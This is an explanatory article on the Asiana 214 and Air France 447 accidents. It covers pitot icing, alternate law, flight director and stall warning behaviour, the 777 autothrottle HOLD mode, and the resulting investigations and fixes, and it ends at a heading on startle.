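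At 11:27:31 the aircraft was at 219 feet and 122 knots, and all four lights were red. The instructor later recalled seeing 120 knots at about 200 feet and wondering whether the autothrottle was working. According to the recorded data, this was about 18 seconds before impact. At 11:27:33.6 he said "it's low" but did not mention speed. The pilot flying answered "yeah" and raised the nose further. Why none of the three men acted on the speed sooner is mainly a question of monitoring and crew coordination.

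A caution alert chimed at 11:27:39.3, when the aircraft was at 124 feet and 114 knots, 11 seconds from impact. Tests after the accident indicated that a go-around begun at this moment would probably have kept the aircraft off the ground.

The instructor called "speed" three and a half seconds later, at about 90 feet and 110 knots, according to NTSB's *Operational Factors*, slides for its board meeting. Within a second he pushed the thrust levers forward. The engines had been at idle for some 70 seconds and took time to respond. Their fan speed (N1) had reached only about 50% when the airspeed fell to its minimum of 103 knots, 34 below the target. By then the aircraft was 39 feet up with its nose at 12 degrees, and the control column was shaking to warn of an approaching stall.

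The instructor called for a go-around at 11:27:47.8. The pilot flying repeated the words 1.7 seconds later, less than a second before the impact at 11:27:50. The engines were then passing 92% N1 and the aircraft had begun to regain speed, reaching 106 knots. Pushing the thrust levers forward about four seconds earlier, when the alert sounded, might have been enough to avoid the impact.

### The impact and the casualties

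The main landing gear and the underside of the rear fuselage hit the seawall, and the tail broke off. The rest of the aircraft slid along the runway. Its rear then lifted until the nose pointed about 30 degrees down, and the aircraft spun about 330 degrees before hitting the ground again. It stopped to the left of the runway, about 2,400 feet from the seawall and 16 seconds after the first impact.

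The crash threw six people out of the aircraft. Four were flight attendants, who were wearing their restraints when the rear galley broke up around their seats. They survived with serious injuries. The other two were passengers who were not wearing seatbelts, and both died. Two firefighting vehicles later rolled over one of them. The NTSB judged that both passengers would probably have stayed in the cabin and survived if they had worn seatbelts.

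Two evacuation slides inflated inside the cabin and temporarily trapped two flight attendants. A fire started in the right engine, which had separated and come to rest against the fuselage. A flight attendant saw the fire and began the evacuation, and 98% of the passengers got out by themselves. Firefighters went in and brought out five others who could not leave on their own. One of the five later died, which raised the number of deaths to three.

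Of the 307 people on board, 49 were seriously injured: 40 passengers, eight of the 12 flight attendants and one of the four pilots. Lacagnina lists another 138 with minor injuries and 117 who were unhurt.

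## What the A330 told its crew when it handed back control

The A330's autopilot disconnected at 02:10:05 with an unmistakable alarm, so Air France 447's pilots knew at once that they had to fly the aircraft. They did not know why the autopilot had disconnected. The cause was probably ice in the airspeed probes. The flight control computers' check for that kind of blockage worked, but no cockpit display named the fault. Most of what follows comes from the systems analysis in the BEA's final report.

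### From ice crystals to disconnection

A pitot probe is a forward-facing tube that measures total pressure, meaning the pressure of the outside air plus the extra pressure created by the aircraft's motion. Other sensors measure static pressure, the pressure of the outside air alone. A computer works out the Mach number, M, from the ratio of the two:

total pressure ÷ static pressure = (1 + 0.2M²)^3.5

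The ratio of total to static pressure is about 1.52 at Mach 0.8 and 1.06 at Mach 0.3. A blockage that lowers the measured total pressure by 30% therefore makes an aircraft at Mach 0.8 appear to be at Mach 0.3. For an A330 at 35,000 feet, the displayed airspeed drops from 272 knots to 97.

Ice crystals bounce off the outside of a probe, so no visible ice builds up there. Some crystals enter the tube, where an electric heater melts them and the water drains out through small holes. In a dense enough cloud, crystals arrive faster than the probe can clear them and pile up inside. The airspeed reading recovers once the crystals thin out, usually after a minute or two. The ice left no physical trace, so the BEA called it only the likely cause, though the way the speeds fell and recovered fits that explanation well.

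The A330 has three probes, each serving a separate speed-measuring system. The flight control computers normally use the middle of the three speeds, which protects them against one bad reading but not against two. On Air France 447 the right-hand speed began to fall at about 02:10:04, and for less than a second the left-hand speed fell too. The computers go into alternate law if the speed they are using drops by more than 30 knots in one second. They did so here, and stayed in alternate law until the end of the flight.

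A different pair of computers runs the autopilot, the autothrust and the flight director, and needs at least two airspeed sources that agree. The same brief drop disconnected the autopilot. At 02:10:07 the third airspeed reading also fell. Within about a second the autothrust disconnected, the thrust locked at its current value and the flight director bars disappeared.

The blockage also made the altitude display wrong. On this version of the A330, the static pressure sensors read slightly high in cruise, and the computers correct for that by an amount that depends on the Mach number. When the measured Mach number fell sharply, the correction shrank, and the pilot flying's display showed the aircraft about 330 feet lower than before. His vertical speed display may also have shown a descent of about 600 feet a minute. The aircraft's real motion gave him little reason to pull the nose up, but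 the BEA lists these readings among the possible reasons he first did so. They cannot explain much beyond that first pull, because regaining 330 feet takes only a slight pull, and he climbed about 2,500 feet in 45 seconds.

### What alternate law removes

Normal law would have kept the A330 from stalling even with the stick held fully back. Air France 447 went into alternate law 2B, the variant that applies when the flight control computers have rejected all three airspeeds. It has no protection against a high angle of attack or a low speed, though it still limits how much load the pilot can put on the wings.

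The pilots had little chance of working out which variant of alternate law they were in. The message reads "PROT LOST" in every variant, even where some protections remain. The only sign specific to the loss of the speed limits was a small red flag beside the airspeed scale. The scale no longer showed the marks for the lowest safe speed and the stall warning speed.

Alternate law 2B also makes the stick work differently in roll and in pitch. Sideways movements act directly on the control surfaces, so the pilot has to correct every roll caused by a gust. In pitch, the stick still commands a load factor (the ratio of lift to weight), and the computers keep the aircraft roughly level if the pilot leaves the stick alone. The pilot flying therefore needed to make constant small corrections in roll and almost none in pitch. One of the BEA's hypotheses about his early pull is that he had difficulty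 treating the two directions differently.

Because the stick controls load factor, an A330 in alternate law can also slow into a stall while nobody touches it. A conventional aircraft, by contrast, settles at a particular speed. If it slows below that speed, its nose tends to drop, which engineers call positive static stability. The pilot then has to pull back more and more to stay level, and can feel from the pull that the aircraft is slow.

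The A330 lacks speed stability in this control law. With the stick centred, the computers keep lift equal to weight. As the speed falls, they raise the nose to increase the angle of attack, then adjust the stabiliser to match. The pilot feels none of this in the stick. If the engines produce too little thrust to hold the speed, the computers keep raising the nose until the wing stalls.

The certification authorities had accepted this behaviour partly because the aircraft's protections would keep it away from a stall. That reasoning is weak for alternate law 2B, which keeps the behaviour but removes the stall protection. Because the stabiliser followed the pilot flying's inputs, he did not need to pull progressively harder as the speed fell. The BEA thought the absence of this cue could have contributed to his failure to recognise the approaching stall. The stall itself resulted from his pulling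 the stick back for most of the decisive minute, which alternate law did not prevent.

### A message screen that never named the fault

Airbus crews are trained to read ECAM, the central message screen, as soon as they have the flight path under control. It lists failures and, in most cases, the actions to take. On Air France 447 it listed the autopilot disconnection, the change to alternate law, the loss of autothrust and other consequences of the blocked probes. No message reported that the airspeeds were unreliable. Each computer generated messages only about its own lost functions.

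The screen has room for seven lines, and lower-priority messages stay hidden until the crew clears the ones above. The order changed quickly as new failures appeared. Between 02:10:18 and 02:10:25 the pilot monitoring read out some of the messages in no clear order. One line gave a maximum speed, 330 knots or Mach 0.82, but no line gave a minimum. The BEA suggested that this could make a crew fear flying too fast, and raising the nose is a natural way to slow down.

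The missing message deserves limited weight, because the crew knew about the airspeed problem without it. The pilot monitoring had said "we've lost the speeds" at 02:10:16, before he started reading from the screen, and the pilot flying had noticed too. But they probably did not realise that the lost speeds explained everything else. The BEA thought they took the messages for further failures.

The pilot monitoring's actions support this. He switched on the wing anti-icing, and later changed the source of both the airspeed and the attitude on the pilot flying's display, although nothing was wrong with the attitude information. Their training had not prepared them for a screen full of messages either. In the simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed that both had done in the previous few months, the speeds disagreed but no messages appeared.

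A clear message would have directed the crew to the unreliable airspeed procedure. Pilots are supposed to memorize its first steps, which include switching off the autopilot, autothrust and flight director and setting a fixed pitch and thrust. Earlier A330 crews had survived the same failure without using the procedure, so it was not essential. On this flight, however, following it would have removed the flight director bars, which soon began to indicate a climb.

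### Flight director bars that came back in a different mode

After a disconnection, the autopilot and autothrust stay off until a pilot presses a button. The flight director stays switched on even when its bars disappear, which happens when the computers lack two usable airspeeds. The bars return by themselves about one second after two airspeeds agree again, but they can return in a different mode. On Air France 447 they first returned in a mode that aims to regain the cruising altitude, and after that in one that holds a rate of climb or descent.

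The flight recorder stored whether the flight director bars were displayed. The BEA worked out which modes were active, and neither pilot announced any mode change.

| Time | Bars | What the vertical mode was set to do |
|---|---|---|
| Until 02:10:08 | Shown | Hold the cruising altitude |
| 02:10:08 to 02:10:17 | Absent | |
| 02:10:17 to 02:10:21 | Shown | Return to the cruising altitude |
| 02:10:21 to 02:10:26 | Absent | |
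| 02:10:26 to 02:10:36 | Shown | Climb at 6,000 feet a minute |
| 02:10:36 to 02:10:42 | Absent | |
| 02:10:42 to 02:10:43 | Shown | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute |
| 02:10:43 to 02:10:47 | Absent | |
| 02:10:47 to 02:11:40 | Shown | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute |

Those climb rates were set automatically. When the mode that holds a rate of climb engages by itself, it uses the aircraft's current rate as its target, so the bars were guiding the pilot flying to continue a climb he had started himself. To know this, he would have had to read the short codes on the mode annunciator while struggling to keep the wings level.

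The flight director bars returned at 02:10:47, four seconds before the long stall warning began. The warning sounded for 54 seconds, and for 49 of them the bars were set to a climb, although the crew could recover only by putting the nose down. The bars reappeared for a few seconds at 02:12:52 and again briefly at 02:13:57, both times with the aircraft deep in the stall.

The BEA thought that disappearing and reappearing made the bars more credible, because their return implied that the guidance was valid again. Their return was poor evidence of that, since the computers test whether two speeds agree, and speeds from two blocked probes can agree. By the BEA's timings, the left-hand and standby speeds were both wrong when the bars returned at 02:10:17 and 02:10:26, so the computers must have been using at least one wrong speed.

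A trade press headline, AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012), overstates the investigators' finding. The recorder did not store the position of the flight director bars, so the BEA reconstructed it from the modes and an incomplete record of the right-hand airspeed. For the bars' returns at 02:10:17 and 02:10:26, it could establish only an upper limit. After the long stall warning began, the reconstruction shows the nose close to where the bars called for it, and on average slightly higher. The BEA concluded from this that the pilot flying "likely attempted to track" them. Elsewhere in the report, it wrote that it was not sure he had followed them, or even that the crew had noticed them come and go.

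The bars did not start the climb. They were absent from 02:10:08 to 02:10:17, when the pilot flying was pulling hardest and the climb built up to some 5,000 feet a minute. When they returned at 02:10:26, they at first indicated that he should lower the nose, as he was then doing and as his colleague was asking. They may well have helped to keep the climb going, and they may have made the stall warning look wrong. The BEA also noted that following them would have led to a pitch of about 12.5 degrees, the figure pilots memorise for a stall warning just after take-off. He may have taken the match as confirmation, though nothing he said shows it.

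### The altitude alert

An altitude alert, a repeated musical chord, sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnection and the long stall warning, 31 of them without a break. The stall warning sounded for at most about two seconds in that period.

The alert correctly signaled that the aircraft was leaving its assigned altitude, which was the most dangerous thing happening at the time. But its chord is the same whether an aircraft is climbing or descending, and no one mentioned it. The BEA treated the alert mainly as noise that made other sounds harder to notice.

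The crew could have silenced the noise by pressing the Master Warning button, which was not lit. At 02:10:47, one of the pilots pressed the lit Master Caution button next to it. This may have been a reflex, or an attempt to stop the noise with the wrong button.

### A stall warning that stopped when it should have sounded

The A330's stall warning is a synthetic voice repeating "stall", followed by a cricket sound. It starts when the angle of attack exceeds a threshold that falls as the Mach number rises. The warning therefore depends on a correct Mach number, which Air France 447 had lost.

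The first two stall warnings lasted 0.9 and 0.4 seconds. The BEA calculated that the second should have lasted about two seconds longer and that a third should have sounded from 02:10:17 to 02:10:19. All three pitot probes were probably blocked at those moments. The computers then had only very low Mach numbers, for which the warning threshold is about 10 degrees, well above the angle of attack the aircraft had reached. The pilots heard only the two brief warnings, and the pilot monitoring asked "what is that?"

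Nothing on the displays confirmed the audible stall warning. The red and black strip that normally marks the stall warning speed on the airspeed scale had disappeared along with the other speed limits. The Master Warning light came on, but it also does so for many other emergencies. The BEA cites experiments in which people under a heavy workload missed alarms, or trusted their eyes over their ears when the two conflicted. It concludes that the crew may not have identified the warning at all. They may equally have heard it and thought it false, and it is impossible to tell which from the recording.

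At about 02:11:45 the stall warning stopped for a different reason. To prevent false alarms, the system rejects angle-of-attack readings when the measured airspeed is below 60 knots, because the sensors are small vanes that need a good flow of air to line up with. But the aircraft was falling steeply. Air was meeting it from more than 40 degrees below the nose, which made its forward-facing airspeed probes read much too low. The measured airspeed fell below 60 knots while the wing was completely stalled.

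From then on the stall warning worked backwards. Pushing the nose down reduced the angle of attack, which made the airspeeds valid again and restarted the warning, and pulling back silenced it. The warning restarted ten times. At least twice, from 02:12:52 and from 02:13:52, the pilot flying pulled back as it sounded, and it stopped. The BEA wrote that he appeared to be reacting to the warning, but the recorded data show only that he pulled back while it was sounding.

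FlightGlobal reported that the warning stopped just as the captain came back, so he had little chance to connect it with what he then saw. This was the most perverse of the four faults, but it probably affected the outcome less than the others. By the time the warning stopped, it had sounded for a long time without either pilot mentioning it, and a recovery was already doubtful.

### What the BEA asked for

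The BEA's final report made five recommendations on these displays and warnings to EASA, the European Aviation Safety Agency, which certifies Airbus aircraft.

| Recommendation | What the BEA wanted EASA to do |
|---|---|
| FRAN-2012-047 | Require a review of how flight directors return, including whether a pilot should have to switch them back on |
| FRAN-2012-048 | Require a review so that the bars disappear, or give suitable guidance, when the stall warning sounds |
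| FRAN-2012-049 | Study a dedicated warning for when a specific check, such as the one for blocked probes, is triggered |
| FRAN-2012-050 | Determine when a visual stall indication should be mandatory alongside the sound |
| FRAN-2012-051 | Require a review of how the stall warning works when measured speeds are very low |

In a sixth recommendation, made in its interim report of July 2011, the BEA asked EASA and the Federal Aviation Administration to evaluate whether airliners should have to display the angle of attack to the pilots. The BEA argued that only a direct reading would let a crew identify a stall quickly. That seems too strong, since pitch, thrust and a rapid descent also pointed to a stall. But an angle of attack above 40 degrees on the main display would have been hard to explain any other way.

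All six are requests for a review, a study or an evaluation, so a regulator could carry out every one without changing the cockpit.

### What EASA and Airbus changed

The quickest changes were to the probes. Earlier icing incidents had led Airbus and Air France to replace the type of Thales probe fitted to the accident aircraft. Air France converted its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash, and finished by 11 June. EASA then banned the old type from A330s and A340s and allowed the newer Thales probe in only one of the three positions. By February 2010 Air France had fitted probes made by Goodrich in all three. EASA also updated its technical standard for pitot probes in October 2009, and in 2011 proposed certification rules that cover ice crystals.

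In December 2010 EASA addressed a danger closely related to the flight director's. If two blocked probes give similar airspeed readings, the autopilot becomes available again and may pitch the aircraft violently when the crew switches it on. EASA's directive asked crews to wait until the airspeeds had been consistent with the flight for 30 seconds before switching it back on, but did not change the autopilot's logic.

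The BEA lists two changes Airbus had made by July 2012: a review of the unreliable airspeed procedure and advice to airlines on simulator training. EASA responded on the day the final report came out, pointing to its work on probes, icing and pilot training, and to a policy it was preparing on how crews interact with automation. Its test pilots had also tried multiple probe blockages in an Airbus simulator and kept the official severity rating at "major", as it was before the accident. The BEA was less satisfied with that rating because it rests on assumptions about crew reactions that had proved wrong on this flight. Using test pilots who know which failure is coming is also a poor way to check whether the displays would reveal it.

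The six recommendations are harder to trace to changes in the cockpit. EASA's *Annual Safety Recommendations Review 2013* (2014) reports that the agency closed 122 recommendations that year, from all accidents and studies. It agreed with 34% of them, agreed in part with 42% and rejected 22%. These totals do not show how it responded to the recommendations on the flight director or the stall warning. Since 2011, EASA has closed a recommendation once it publishes the terms of reference for a new rule, so a recommendation can be closed years before the rule exists.

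The clearest match is with FRAN-2012-049. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) records that Airbus planned a red message, "NAV ALL SPD UNCERTAIN", which would direct the crew to the unreliable airspeed procedure. Airbus intended to introduce it on new A320-family aircraft in 2019, ten years after the accident, and to offer it for older aircraft with suitable computers. The A330 belongs to a different family. The message would have supplied the diagnosis missing from Air France 447's screen, but it would not by itself have changed how the flight director bars return or when the stall warning cuts out.

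## How the 777's autothrottle stopped controlling speed

Air France 447's pilots heard an alarm when their autopilot disconnected, but Asiana 214's pilots got no alarm when the autothrottle stopped controlling speed, because nothing had failed. The autothrottle was still switched on and working as Boeing had designed it. Most of the technical detail below comes from the NTSB's accident report, as Albright quotes it.

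### Flight level change and HOLD

The 777's autothrottle controls speed only in the mode labelled SPD. In its four other modes, it sets thrust for another purpose or does not adjust it.

Flight level change mode takes the aircraft to a selected altitude. The autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose, while the autothrottle, in a mode labelled THR, supplies the thrust for the climb or descent. In a descent, the thrust levers normally end up at idle. The autothrottle then switches to HOLD and stops moving them, which is safe as long as the autopilot is controlling speed.

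When the controller cleared Asiana 214 for the approach at 11:21:49, the autopilot was in flight level change and the autothrottle was in HOLD, a routine mode. About two minutes later, the pilot flying switched the autopilot to a mode that holds a descent rate, and the autothrottle changed from HOLD to SPD without either pilot touching it.

### How the pilot flying turned off speed control

At 11:26:25.7 the autopilot went back into flight level change. The aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, and the selected altitude was still 3,000 feet. The mode has no separate settings for climb and descent, so to descend, the pilot flying would first have had to select an altitude below the aircraft's own.

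The autothrottle changed from speed mode (SPD) to thrust mode (THR) to supply thrust for a climb. The nose rose partly because the aircraft was flying at 172 knots, above the selected speed of 152.

The autothrottle stopped controlling speed seven seconds before it entered HOLD, the mode to which the NTSB summary links the loss of automatic speed control. For the first three of those seconds, the autopilot controlled speed by adjusting the aircraft's pitch. The pilot flying then disconnected the autopilot, which left no automatic system controlling speed. He then pulled the thrust levers back to idle against the autothrottle, and this put the autothrottle into HOLD.

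| From | Vertical mode | Autothrottle mode | System controlling speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:21:49 or earlier | Flight level change | HOLD | Autopilot |
| 11:23:57 | Hold a descent rate | SPD | Autothrottle |
| 11:26:25.7 | Flight level change | THR | Autopilot |
| 11:26:28.8 (autopilot off) | Flight level change | THR | None |
| 11:26:33 | Flight level change | HOLD | None |

Flight level change stayed active after the autopilot was off because the flight director uses the same modes.

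In HOLD, the autothrottle removes power from the motors that drive the thrust levers, so thrust stays wherever the pilot puts it. Cox explains in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that pilots of older aircraft had to disengage the autothrottle to make a temporary thrust adjustment. Boeing created HOLD so that pilots could just move the levers. This makes sense for a pilot who intends to control the thrust, but the pilot flying Asiana 214 was only trying to stop an unwanted climb.

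### Why HOLD did not end

Any of five conditions would have taken the autothrottle out of HOLD.

| Condition | Asiana 214 |
|---|---|
| The aircraft reaches the selected altitude | It was descending away from 3,000 feet |
| A pilot selects a new vertical or autothrottle mode | Neither pilot did |
| A pilot turns off the autothrottle arming switches | Neither pilot did |
| A pilot pushes the thrust past its limit | The instructor pushed the levers forward only in the last seven seconds |
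| The autopilot and both flight directors are off | One flight director stayed on |

The crew missed the last condition by one switch. On visual approaches, Asiana's pilots had an informal practice of turning both flight directors off and then turning the pilot monitoring's back on. Both pilots told investigators that the instructor had done this, but the recorded data show that he turned off only the pilot flying's flight director, at 11:26:43.

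When the autopilot and both flight directors are off, no vertical mode is active, and the autothrottle resets to SPD. The pilot flying had selected 137 knots five seconds earlier, and the NTSB concluded that the autothrottle would have maintained that speed. The levers would presumably have stayed at idle until the aircraft slowed to 137 knots, at about 500 feet, and then moved forward.

The NTSB board slides record that Boeing's operations and training manuals for the 777 did not mention the reset. The instructor therefore had little reason to think the order in which he moved the two switches could affect the aircraft's speed.

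His own flight director stayed on, showing the pitch that would hold 137 knots. With the engines at idle, following it would have required lowering the nose as the aircraft slowed. This would have maintained the speed but taken the aircraft further below the path.

### The protection that did not engage

The 777 also had a feature that pilots call autothrottle wake-up. If the autothrottle is armed but not engaged, and the speed stays below a threshold for one second, the autothrottle engages and adds thrust. Cox puts the threshold at 8 knots below the reference landing speed when the flaps are set to 30. Asiana 214's reference speed was 132 knots, so its threshold was 124 knots.

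The aircraft slowed from 130 knots at 11:27:24.1 to 122 at 11:27:31.0, or about 1.16 knots a second. It therefore reached 124 knots after another

(130 − 124) ÷ 1.16 ≈ 5.2 seconds

which is about 11:27:29. Adding the one-second delay, wake-up would have acted at about 230 feet, 20 seconds before impact and some 13 seconds before the instructor pushed the levers forward. The NTSB arrived at the same 20 seconds and wrote that the extra power "may have prevented the accident".

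The autothrottle's wake-up function did not act because the autothrottle was already engaged, in HOLD mode. In an article for Informa Markets, Robert Sumwalt, an NTSB board member at the time of the investigation, calls it a paradox that the autothrottle can re-engage to protect the speed if pilots disconnect it, but not if they override it and leave it connected.

That might not have worked on this flight either, because the flight director's vertical mode was still flight level change. According to a note apparently taken from an earlier 777 manual and posted in the pilots' forum thread *777 Autothrottle wake up*, the autothrottle does not engage automatically in that mode.

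### What the crew saw and believed

The mode annunciator was correct throughout. From 11:26:33 it showed HOLD for the autothrottle and FLCH SPD (flight level change) for the vertical mode. A green box surrounded HOLD for the first ten seconds, while the pilots discussed the flight director and the target speed and the pilot flying selected 137 knots. None of the three men in the cockpit remembered seeing the autothrottle's mode change.

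Reading the word might not have helped the pilot flying. He told investigators that the autothrottle always maintained the selected speed while it was on, and that after a manual override it resumed control once the pilot let go of the levers. He thought it didn't matter whether he had pressed the flight level change button, because he was flying by hand by then.

He also expected the autothrottle to apply go-around thrust if the aircraft reached its minimum speed. The Airbus A320 he had flown before has a protection called alpha floor, which does this when the angle of attack gets too high. His simulator training on the 777 had probably strengthened this belief. An instructor had shown him wake-up working, and he said he was "astonished" by it. But Cox writes that the demonstration did not cover the case in which HOLD prevents wake-up. He admitted to investigators that he was not confident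 he understood the system and needed to study it more.

Some of Asiana's 777 instructors did not understand the autothrottle either. NTSB investigators asked four of the airline's 777 instructor captains what it would do if a pilot pulled the levers back in much the same situation. Two correctly said it would go into HOLD. One said it would stay in SPD and move the levers forward again, and the fourth did not know. The airline's 777 chief pilot knew that HOLD gave no low-speed protection and thought his pilots knew too, but the training curriculum did not include it. A contract instructor who had taught 777 simulator sessions for Asiana since 2006 said he had learned it only from a 2012 update to Boeing's manual.

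An Asiana ground instructor had seen the autothrottle fail to maintain speed three times, and described it as an anomaly to a class that included the pilot flying. According to Rosenkrans, Roger Cox of the NTSB said that Asiana neither changed its manuals nor asked Boeing about it.

These interviews cover a few people at one airline, most of whom spoke after the crash had drawn attention to the subject. Sumwalt found similar gaps in pilots' understanding elsewhere. The head of 777 training at a large US airline told him that, before the accident, pilots had not understood the limitation well. Four years after the crash, Sumwalt asked a United Airlines 777 captain whether the autothrottle would wake up in HOLD, and the captain answered incorrectly.

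### Research on mode awareness

In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how airline pilots deal with cockpit automation. They used the term "automation surprises" for when an automatic system does something its operators did not expect, or fails to do something they expected. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), they argued that the typical mode error was changing. With simpler devices, people mostly took an action that suited a different mode. As systems gained more modes and began to switch between them automatically, people increasingly failed to notice a change and step in.

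The crew of Asiana 214 made two errors within eight seconds. The pilot flying selected flight level change when the altitude setting called for a climb, and then nobody noticed the autothrottle go into HOLD.

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tested how well pilots track modes in *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007). Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots flew an hour-long scenario in a full simulator, with events designed to make the automation hard to follow. The researchers recorded the pilots' eye movements and actions and tested their understanding of the automation. The pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than at the mode annunciations. They often failed to check modes they had selected and missed automatic mode changes. Sometimes they looked at an annunciation without working out what it meant for the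 aircraft.

The study put twenty pilots in a deliberately difficult scenario, so it doesn't show how often crews miss mode changes in normal service. But it suggests that the Asiana crew's failure to notice HOLD was not a freak lapse, and it gives reason to doubt any design that relies on a short code to announce the end of speed control. It also gives one reason to fault the crew, because the study's pilots did watch their basic instruments, and the airspeed display would have shown the problem even to a crew that had missed every mode change.

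The third kind of failure in the simulator, seeing a code without understanding its consequences, fits what the pilot flying believed. Experience in service may be the main remedy. Rosenkrans reports that NTSB investigator William Bramble cited a 2012 study in which 60% of pilots said they did not feel fully comfortable with their understanding of a new aircraft's autoflight system until they had flown it in service for about three months. The pilots estimated that they had learned about 42% of what they knew about the system by flying in service. The pilot flying Asiana 214 had made eight flights on the 777.

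### The test pilots' warnings

Regulators had known about the behaviour since at least 2010, when a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) test pilot encountered it in a Boeing 787, whose autothrottle logic is essentially the same as the 777's. The pilot, who had 500 hours on the 777, had started a flight level change but had to interrupt it because of other traffic, and the autothrottle went into HOLD. He saw the speed falling and let it continue, expecting the autothrottle to add thrust, but eventually had to add it himself.

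EASA noticed the same gap in the wake-up feature during six 787 validation flights in May 2011. Certification rules did not require the feature, so limiting it broke no rule. But EASA wrote that pilots might see the exceptions as an inconsistency, that inconsistent automation had often contributed to accidents, and that removing the exceptions would make the aircraft safer.

Boeing responded by adding clearer guidance to the 787's manuals. In a statement attached to the accident report, Sumwalt objected that nothing was done for the 777. That may be a little too strong, since the contract instructor described a 2012 update to the 777 manual. Sumwalt's later statement that Boeing's manuals did not mention the exception is also hard to reconcile with the instructor's account, and with the Asiana chief pilot's remark that the manual contained it. Cox's criticism that the manual was "less than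 clear" seems safer. The slides and simulator sessions used to train the pilot flying did not cover the exception.

### Asiana's case against Boeing's

In their filings with the NTSB in the spring of 2014, Asiana blamed both its pilots and the autothrottle, while Boeing blamed only the pilots, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Asiana faults automatic throttles in doomed flight* (2014).

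Asiana accepted that its crew should have monitored the speed and abandoned the landing, but argued that the pilots had reasonably believed the autothrottle would keep the aircraft fast enough, and that Boeing should have designed it to do so even in HOLD. The airline also wanted an audible warning whenever the autothrottle entered a mode that did not maintain speed (Lowy and Mendoza, 2014, *Asiana Crash Investigators Point to Pilot Mismanagement, Confusion in SFO Incident*). It asked for a better low-speed alert too, because the existing one left too little time to recover near the ground with the engines at idle (AINonline, 2014).

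Boeing answered that the autothrottle had worked properly and that many visual and tactile cues had alerted the crew. The thrust levers were one such cue. They move when the autothrottle changes the thrust, so a pilot with a hand on them could have felt that they were at idle. None of the pilots could later remember where the levers had been.

The best argument for HOLD is that pilots should be able to move the thrust levers without the autothrottle resisting them. That is a good reason to let a pilot override the autothrottle, but little reason to keep it inactive half a minute later, when the aircraft is too slow and nobody is touching the levers. Boeing had already accepted that the autothrottle could add thrust without a pilot's command, since the wake-up function did so in other situations. It is hard to see why a crew that had overridden the autothrottle needed this protection less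 than one that had disconnected it.

Asiana's position had a weakness too, because its own chief pilot understood the limitation and the airline could have added a slide about it to its course. John Cox, a safety consultant and former airline pilot, told Lowy and Mendoza that Asiana "has a point", but that all highly automated aircraft have such conditions. He said the industry had known about this one and trained for it for years. The interviews with Asiana's instructors suggest that the training had not worked very well.

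### What the NTSB decided

The NTSB named the crew's actions as the probable cause. It listed the complexity of the autothrottle and the autopilot flight director system among the contributing factors, and said that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described these systems inadequately, which made a mode error more likely. It wrote that a simpler design and better training could both help prevent such errors, though it did not call the existing design defective.

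Christopher Hart, the acting chairman, said the crew had relied too much on systems they did not fully understand. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that Boeing immediately denied that the automation had contributed, while Asiana agreed with the finding about complexity.

AOPA's *'The human must be the boss'* reported at the time that the board members disagreed about the remedy. Sumwalt wanted to recommend that Boeing redesign the autothrottle's wake-up logic, but lost the vote 3–1.

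The NTSB issued 27 recommendations, many about firefighting and survival. Its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), a letter to the FAA, contains most of those on the autothrottle and low-speed alerts. A separate letter to Asiana, also titled *Safety Recommendation* (2014), deals with the flight directors.

| Recommendation | Sent to | Action requested |
|---|---|---|
| A-14-37 and -38 | FAA | Require better 777 training on autothrottle modes and wake-up, and require airlines to use it |
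| A-14-39 and -40 | FAA | Require the stall protection demonstration to show when the autothrottle gives no low-speed protection, and require airlines to use it |
| A-14-41 | FAA | Convene experts on how best to train crews to understand automation |
| A-14-42 | FAA | Review how the 777's automatic systems control airspeed, and use the results to guide designers |
| A-14-43 | FAA | Have specialists write design requirements for context-dependent low-energy alerts |
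| A-14-54 | Asiana | Tell 777 pilots to turn off both flight directors on a visual approach if they are not following them |

The NTSB asked for low-energy alerts because the warning on Asiana 214 came too late. The 777's low-speed alert was designed to prevent stalls in cruise, where a crew has plenty of height to recover. On this approach it sounded only 11 seconds before impact. The engines took about six seconds to go from idle to over 90% fan speed, so the crew had at most five seconds to recognise the problem and push the thrust levers forward. The NTSB wanted an alert whose threshold could account for the aircraft's speed, height and engine response time.

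### The software fix

Boeing later made the change Sumwalt had lost the vote on. According to a proposed rule (FAA, 2022), an update called Block Point 17B gave the 777's autothrottle more authority and made the low-speed alert sound earlier. On updated aircraft, the autothrottle reportedly leaves HOLD when the speed falls into the amber band, the strip on the speed scale marking speeds too low for normal manoeuvring. It then adds more thrust the further the speed drops.

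The update also introduced a new fault. A pilot who was about to land pushed the thrust levers forward to go around, but the autothrottle did not disconnect as it should have. It stayed in IDLE mode and drove the levers back to idle when the pilot released them, so the aircraft became too slow during the go-around. This shows why Boeing was wary of automation that moves the levers against the pilot's wishes, although the cause was a software error rather than the decision to extend the protection. Boeing fixed the error in the next version, 17C.

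The FAA had not made 17B mandatory. It required the protection only as part of 17C, which it ordered to correct the go-around fault and an unrelated problem with wing anti-ice valves. That order, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024), took effect on 23 April 2024, almost eleven years after the accident. The FAA refused Boeing's request to delete a statement that the 777 fleet had "insufficient low-speed protection". That statement is much closer to Asiana's position in 2014 than to Boeing's.

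The directive covers 353 US-registered aircraft. The software costs at most $13,395 per aircraft to install, but the FAA estimated that about 100 of them might also need new computer hardware, with parts costing up to $762,500 each. United Airlines and the Nigerian airline Air Peace asked for 48 months to complete those upgrades. The FAA kept the limit at 36 months, so US operators have until April 2027.

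The software is the clearest response to the accident, but it applies to only one aircraft type, while the NTSB had asked for low-energy alert requirements for commercial aircraft generally. Asiana said in 2014 that it had already carried out the training recommendations addressed to it.

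## Startle and surprise

Better displays and software cannot prevent every unexpected takeover, so crews also have to handle the first seconds after one occurs. The BEA wrote that the startle effect "played a major role" in the loss of Air France 447's flight path. European airlines now have to cover startle in their training. Startle explains the first few seconds after the autopilot disconnected better than the minute that followed, and very little about Asiana 214.

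### A reflex and a failed expectation

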